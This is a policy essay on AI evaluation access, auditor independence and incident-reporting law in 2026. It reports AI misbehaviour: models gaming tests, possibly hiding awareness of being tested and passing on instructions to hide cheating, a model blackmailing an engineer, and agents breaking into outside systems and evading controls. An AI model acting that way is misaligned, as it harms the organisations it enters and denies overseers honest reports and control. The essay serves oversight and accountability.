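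METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported this, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse misbehaviour too. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that in tests by another evaluator, Apollo Research, Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. It said an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not determine whether this had happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

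### What evaluators may see and say

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Code of Practice asks developers to provide "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". A company can therefore invite an evaluator, give it a few days with a restricted version and report truthfully that outsiders tested the model.

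The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its report. It had accepted a similar condition for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change its conclusions about Sol or their tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

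METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of how developers use AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, and none had the right to approve the final publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the control the companies kept. They could redact private information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the study without METR disclosing that it had taken part, so readers cannot tell whether any others did.

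METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway, but a company that can refuse to take part next year can get gentler treatment even without a veto.

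Outside evaluators can test a closed model independently once it is on sale, but they usually need the developer's help to test it before release, see its full reasoning or remove its safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, of which 12 were partnerships with a developer. The three without company involvement all concerned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

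Evaluators' access has sometimes worked well. When METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, it could use material Anthropic had provided for an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that material included five passages missing from the public version of the report covered by the earlier review, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also reviewed successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage and listed how its own reviews differed. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public text differed from the version it had seen in any way that affected its opinions, which makes it risky for a company to show an evaluator one document and publish another.

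### The argument that the science is too young

Developers often say that evaluation science is "nascent", meaning too new to support detailed rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that this claim helps companies avoid binding regulation.

Yew and Judge begin with the way AI companies describe their own tests. Safety frameworks depend on evaluations being reliable enough to show when a model needs more safeguards. Anthropic has said that its tests provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed". But when governments propose rules, the same companies emphasise how immature the science is. In a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then call for more research, which they help to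 fund. Yew and Judge argue that this research makes the companies' voluntary frameworks look more scientific, and so makes binding rules seem less necessary.

They worry about who ends up in charge while the science matures. They do not claim that evaluations are useless or that the researchers are insincere. They compare the resulting system to the credit-rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate them generously.

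The companies are right that the science of evaluation is immature, and evaluators who do not build frontier models agree. METR's three estimates for a single model differ by a factor of more than 20. Paskov and colleagues call the field nascent and warn that rigid standards could do harm, because tests go out of date and their questions leak into training data.

But Paskov and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose an official European taskforce of independent researchers to set standards for evaluations and keep revising them. The standards would cover sample sizes, strong elicitation and the release of enough detail for others to repeat a test. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but it is also a reason to let someone other than the developer choose the test, since a self-interested tester has more options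 when few methods are settled.

Yew and Judge's theory does not easily explain some later events. A year after Amodei's letter, Anthropic supported SB 53, so caution about the science did not lead the company to oppose every binding law. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, as a company worried about prescriptive rules would want. The argument that the science is still new probably did more to shape the law's content than to prevent its passage.

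A developer that thinks its tests are too unreliable for a regulator to use should also hesitate to rely on them when deciding to release a powerful model. Checking whether it does is one way to test its sincerity.

### When a high danger rating helps sales

A company could also exaggerate a danger for commercial reasons. Saying that a model is "too dangerous to release without special safeguards" suggests that it is extremely capable, which the company might want customers and investors to believe. Even if it doesn't exaggerate, it could welcome the publicity.

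Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 partly fits this suspicion. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in one test the model made people about 2.5 times as successful at planning bioweapons-related tasks. That was just below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards, but Anthropic applied them anyway. On the day the company put the model on sale, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the model might help someone make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts.

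A cautious company would have acted in much the same way. The score was close to the threshold, and the example of repeated runs shows that a score slightly below a threshold is weak evidence that the model's ability is below it too. Companies could not avoid criticism if they were faulted both for treating such a score as below the threshold and for treating it as above.

Few companies would issue a warning for publicity if it led them to delay a launch or turn customers away. Anthropic's rating cost it fairly little, because the company added safeguards but kept selling. Obsolete also notes that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next safety level, including its warning-sign tests, before training a model that needed Level 3, and had since dropped the part about tests. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that version of its policy in 2024. The rating therefore triggered fewer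 duties in 2025 than it would have under the original promise.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and called Sacks's account convenient for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors. Even sincere warnings can be inaccurate, but outsiders who can repeat the tests can correct a developer that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements that make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

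### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might see early results, rejected tests and internal disagreements that are left out of system cards. The evaluator could notice, for example, that a team had run a test five times and reported only one of the runs.

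The companies then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

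Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters allowed a company to block the publication of confidential information. The power this gives a company depends on what it calls confidential. Details of how a model reasons or how a monitoring system works may be both valuable to a competitor and essential to judging the risk.

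RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final official report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

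Anthropic announced the terms of outside evaluator METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

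These terms address many of the objections to METR's earlier agreements, but Anthropic does not offer them to every evaluator. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third.

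Caution is reasonable in that field because a careless report could teach someone how to build a weapon. But redaction could address that risk, while a right of approval also lets the developer block criticism. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This may not influence SecureBio, but an evaluator that wants those benefits has a reason not to annoy the company that decides whether to grant them.

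Six people also cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established process, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up. A bank also cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised outside audits, is voluntary too.

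### The employees who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators learn less from their access to a developer if its employees are afraid to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

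OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni denied sharing any intellectual property.

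Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published the evidence, possibly to protect the employees' privacy or its own position. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, especially if they don't know what their former colleagues did wrong. A contract that listed what employees may discuss with evaluators would help.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the dispute as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests the relationship had not broken down, although the work may have started before the firings.

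### Is METR independent?

Since METR has the best access at Anthropic, its independence matters. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, responded to Amodei's proposal by telling companies to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The quotation appears in a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its factual claims need to be checked against other sources.

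METR differs from an auditor paid by its client. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. Most of its income comes from donations, including from the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August, METR said in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. No single evaluation fee could have much influence over an organisation with that much funding.

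METR has indirect links to investors. Its list of supporters includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to the column, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. The funding rules on METR's public page cover companies and their employees but do not mention investors. METR does promise to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Money from an investor in a company that METR evaluates seems to belong in those disclosures.

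A second allegation, made by the writer Kevin Bass, is that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it and cites a *Forbes* estimate that could put the donated holding above $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Even if he does not benefit personally, a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. METR's list of supporters does not include the two organisations Bass identifies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

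Sacks is also right that METR employs former Anthropic staff. But El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it also employs people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at both. These ties do not obviously favour Anthropic over its rivals, but they could still lead METR's staff to share the industry's outlook or make them reluctant to offend possible future employers. Barnes has said METR must compete directly with the laboratories for staff who understand the newest safety research. An evaluator that hired nobody from the industry would avoid these ties but would struggle to follow the companies' arguments.

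In March 2026, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring after an exercise much like the later one at OpenAI. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a risk report in a more recent review but agreed that the risk was low. METR clearly does criticise Anthropic, but a critic could reply that it has not yet had to tell its most generous host that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

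The stronger evidence against METR's independence comes from METR itself and concerns access rather than donors. It gets free computing from the companies, needs their permission for its most informative work, and has admitted making some judgement calls with the relationship in mind. In a confidentiality policy published in February, METR (2026) also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on laboratories. METR probably has to accept such a rule to get access, but the rule means that its silence about a company should not reassure outsiders.

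### What changes when someone else chooses the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix such conflicts comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment there. State law required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

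The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. The control group kept the old system. For the other plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

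Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had recorded readings just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones, presumably because the regulator was now more likely to learn the truth.

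The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat measurements. Still, the combined effect was large, and the arrangement is a useful comparison for those proposed or adopted for AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main protection against a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Auditor's reputation and licence |
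| Gujarat, reformed system | Regulator, at random | Central fund | Repeat measurements and pay for accuracy |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No shared financial interests, and a fee that cannot depend on the findings |
| California, AB 1405 | Left unchanged | Left unchanged | Public register and complaints |
| Anthropic and METR | Developer | METR's donors | METR's right to publish and to dispute redactions |

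The Illinois audit is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reform, because the developer chooses the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings, so a developer cannot offer more for a clean report. But the audit is annual, and the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left because the audit was too strict. Illinois could weaken the incentive to be lenient by having the state choose the auditor, or by guaranteeing each auditor several years' work.

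AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in 2025, is more modest. In its 2025 form, it would have the state's Government Operations Agency run a public register of AI auditors and accept reports of misconduct by them. The register could help expose auditors that repeatedly mislead the public. But a developer could still choose the most lenient registered auditor, and Gujarat's auditors were already licensed. The register would also have little effect under SB 53, which requires no audits.

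Gujarat's audit reforms would be harder to apply to AI. Technicians can return to a chimney with the same instrument and find out whether an auditor lied, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as METR's three estimates suggest. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be risky until there is a reliable answer to check their findings against. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. Some of those share former colleagues or donors with the developers.

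Central payment is easier to adopt. A state could charge large developers a fee and use it to pay an auditor that the state selects, and the companies would hardly notice the cost. The state could also rerun a random sample of the tests that support a company's safety claims, using the final model and the company's own set-up. This would catch a developer that had run a test five times and reported the best result, but it would not show whether the company had chosen the right tests.

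## How can incident reporting be narrowed, delayed or used to build a reputation?

A developer can't prepare for an incident the way it can for an evaluation or an audit, and an incident may expose a danger that no test covered. Incident reports are therefore some of the most useful documents the new laws require, and some of the most awkward for a company to write. A developer can read the legal definition of an incident narrowly and file nothing, keep investigating while a deadline approaches, or publish its own account first and present itself as the careful company. There is now some evidence about how developers respond, because several times in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) got into systems they had no permission to enter.

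### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines as one of four kinds of event. Two require a death or an injury, caused either by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights or by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which most naturally means harm above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth, a model deceiving its own developer, is the only kind that can count without any harm, but it must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

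The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is narrow. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already be one of the four kinds. Even if thieves were about to use stolen weights in an attack, the theft would not start either deadline until somebody was hurt.

Legislators had broader wording available. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the 2024 bill's definition, which covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, for example, stolen weights, failed controls or a model acting without a user's request. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, reproduced by FindLaw, also uses a broader definition, which includes stolen weights if the theft damages property. SB 53 therefore defines the same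 phrase in two ways, and the duty to report uses the narrower definition.

The European reporting duty, in *Article 55(1)(c)* of the EU AI Act, covers general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), refers to an incident or malfunction of an "AI system". The incident or malfunction must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

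An AI system is a finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the component inside it. A model still in training may not belong to any system, so a developer whose model escaped during training could argue that no AI system had malfunctioned. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". This favours a broader reading that covers models in development, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties.

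*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the Act is organised around risk but defines a serious incident as an outcome, so a case where a model nearly causes a disaster does not count.

Official guidance has not resolved these questions. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains how to report incidents involving high-risk systems but does not cover the duty for general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields also notes. The Commission published a form for that duty in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form is less useful to a company deciding whether it has to report than to one that has already decided to.

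The Code of Practice is more specific. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including before release.

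The developer applies all these definitions to itself first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its safety framework under SB 53, describes how OpenAI investigates an incident and analyses whether any law requires a report. If it decides that one does, it gathers the information and reports within the legal deadline. This procedure is sensible, but it matters when the deadline starts. California's 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A company that knew the facts on 1 March but took until 15 April to conclude that they met the definition could argue that it discovered the incident only in April.

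### The same facts under two laws

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model that is large enough to fall under both laws. The model breaks out of the test environment and destroys the shipping records of a logistics company in Hamburg, which spends €20 million on repairs. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not try to hide its actions from the developer.

California would not require a report, because the damage is about 2% of the $1 billion threshold and the incident meets no other part of the definition. A developer that had signed the European Code would probably have to report within 15 days for serious harm to property, or within five days if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Small changes to the facts can reverse these results.

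| Facts | SB 53 | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| The model destroys €20 million of records | No report | Report within 15 days, or five for a serious breach |
| As above, and the disruption breaks a warehouse worker's wrist | Report within 15 days, for loss of control causing injury | As above |
| The model harms nobody outside but falsifies its logs to deceive the developer | Report within 15 days if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no report |

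In California, a broken wrist can trigger an incident report when €20 million of damage does not. The event in the last row may be the most worrying of the three for anyone trying to predict a catastrophe, but whether it must be reported in California depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk.

### Four incidents in 2026

The table below gives the main dates for four incidents, with those for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in Australian time.

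| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September |
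| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack soon after recognising it. According to its August 2026 technical report, it concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that it said so publicly the next day. The more serious delay came earlier, because Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI could not have disclosed its role before knowing about it, but California's attorney general alleges that it had ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, according to CBS News. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not address this kind of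 delay.

SB 53 may not have required a report, because the attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage, unless the agents' behaviour met the deception test. The European Code probably did require one, since OpenAI has signed it and had described the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI published a blog post within five days, but that is not a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

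The Medicare case is harder to excuse. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the portal's blocks and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. For about a month after OpenAI knew of the flaw, someone else could have exploited it.

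None of the AI reporting duties described here seems to have applied. The breach did not fit any of California's four kinds of incident, the portal was outside Europe, and Australia was still considering whether to make such reports mandatory. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company had been reviewing billions of agent runs and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

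This explains why OpenAI did not send a complete account in August, but not why it sent nothing. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to warn people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The Australian government was also slow. Its staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported the public announcement five days after that. In the meantime, a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, but a victim can also be embarrassed that it failed to notice a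 breach.

The public learned about the German wiki from outside researchers, who found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. The company's reasons, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, were that the episode was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour OpenAI had already reported.

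The Next Web agrees that the episode does not fit cleanly into the Code's categories, and nothing suggests that it met California's definition either. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but the company could choose how to label the episode, and calling it a research finding let OpenAI decide whether and when to publish it. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer that label, because it was already dealing with the reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

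Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems. The delay of up to four months includes the time Anthropic took to find the breaches and the time it took to announce them. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic may have searched its old records when it heard about Hugging Face, as a responsible company would. It may also have preferred to announce bad news while a rival was attracting most of the attention. The dates fit both explanations. California would require a report only if the breaches caused injury or enormous damage, or involved certain kinds of deception. Any European duty to report would depend on how serious the breaches were and whom they affected.

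The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the industry lacks a common standard, but if every company benefits from delay, the industry has little reason to create one.

### Why a company might stay silent or speak first

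Disclosing incidents can expose a company to legal action and put off customers. After the Hugging Face attack became public, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California later sued. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the lawsuit, he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A company that searches thoroughly for misbehaviour will find more of it, so its opponents can quote a larger number. Customers may also hesitate to give an agent access to their files after reading that a similar agent broke into a government website.

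Searching for incidents also costs money. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry's members that it had notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents. It has also said that it spends more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year, on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. A rival that doesn't search avoids this cost and has nothing to report. A law that requires developers to report the incidents they discover, but not to search for them, therefore puts the more diligent company at a disadvantage.

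A company that discloses an incident first can choose how to describe it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose persistence led to new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. It said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its existing strategy of releasing models in stages and learning from their use. That may be the right lesson, but a critic could take the same failures as a reason to test for longer before anyone uses such a model. OpenAI published the post on the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, although it may well have written most of the post earlier.

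In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing model misbehaviour and included six reports. In one case, an unreleased model had passed on instructions to hide occasions when it had cheated. Outside researchers can learn from such a report, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. The company warned that the six cases were not a complete list and did not show how often models misbehave.

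OpenAI sorts incidents into three groups, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track.

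Publishing such cases later is good for security, because an early announcement can reveal a flaw that the victim has not fixed. But this leaves the mildest incidents with the firmest deadlines, so readers may see many small, well-explained failures while the serious ones are still under investigation. OpenAI's post did not appear to mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The slower schedule for serious cases would explain the omission, and OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice in such cases "as soon as possible". A fixed deadline for warning victims privately would keep them informed without revealing the flaw to the public.

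Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* presents the new framework as an attempt to build a strong foundation before OpenAI's delayed stock-market listing. The article offers no direct evidence of that motive, and a company that sincerely wanted more openness might have published a similar framework. A better test is whether OpenAI discloses damaging incidents before others do. So far, it has told Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed, but it acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

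The framework could also influence future law. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Regulators who need a definition quickly may start from the one OpenAI already uses. OpenAI would then have helped decide which incidents the law treats as urgent, much as the employers Edelman studied helped decide what counted as fair treatment.

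### What confidential reports hide

SB 53 keeps the reports it does require confidential by exempting them from California's public records law, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January.

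Confidentiality has advantages. Engineers may describe a failure more frankly if they don't expect their words to become public, and a public report might explain how to repeat an attack. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

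California has copied only part of this arrangement. SB 53 withholds incident reports from the public but offers no similar waiver, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, may pass the reports to other government bodies. A developer with a borderline case therefore still has reason to say little, and its reports may be less candid than those in the aviation system.

Anonymity is also harder to arrange when only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the annual report gives only a total of four incidents, nobody outside government will know whether four developers had one each or one developer had all four. Customers and investors would treat those situations very differently. If the office adds enough detail to make the report useful, informed readers may guess which company was involved.

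The state could publish the developer's name, the date and the type of incident once any victim had fixed the flaw, and keep the technical details confidential. Some companies would become more hesitant to report borderline incidents, but the public could see repeated failures and evaluators would know when to ask questions. The case for secrecy is strongest while publication would help an attacker, and it usually weakens with time.

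### Near misses, deadlines and reports from victims

A near-miss duty would require companies to report dangerous events that happened to cause little harm. SB 1047's wording is one possible template, but a company could still argue that an event had not "demonstrably" increased the risk. A trigger based on observable facts would leave less room for argument. For instance, the duty could require a developer to report whenever its model entered another organisation's computer system without permission. That would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and Anthropic's three breaches, whether or not anyone was hurt. It might not have covered the wiki incident, so a second trigger could apply when agents escape a test environment or evade monitoring.

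Bonta's figure of 80 incidents suggests that officials could handle the reports such rules would produce, at least for now, and California's form has only four short items. Companies might still object that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. The greater danger is that companies would look less hard for incidents so that they have fewer to report. Legislators could discourage this by requiring developers to keep records of agents' activity and review them regularly, and by reducing penalties for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself.

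Fixed deadlines work best when the first report can be incomplete. If OpenAI had had a duty to warn the victim of the Medicare breach from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a notice by 15 August, and a 15-day rule by 27 August. New York will apply a 72-hour rule to reports to the state from January. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which weakens the argument for waiting until an investigation ends. The reporting period could start when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident, so that a company could not postpone the deadline by taking longer to classify the event.

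A deadline for reporting to the state would not necessarily have helped Services Australia. SB 53 does not require developers to tell an organisation when a model has attacked it, and reports under the European Code go to the authorities. A separate duty to warn victims would let them repair their systems and decide for themselves whether to make the attack public. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Such reporting is worth having, but its practical value will depend on details such as who must be told.

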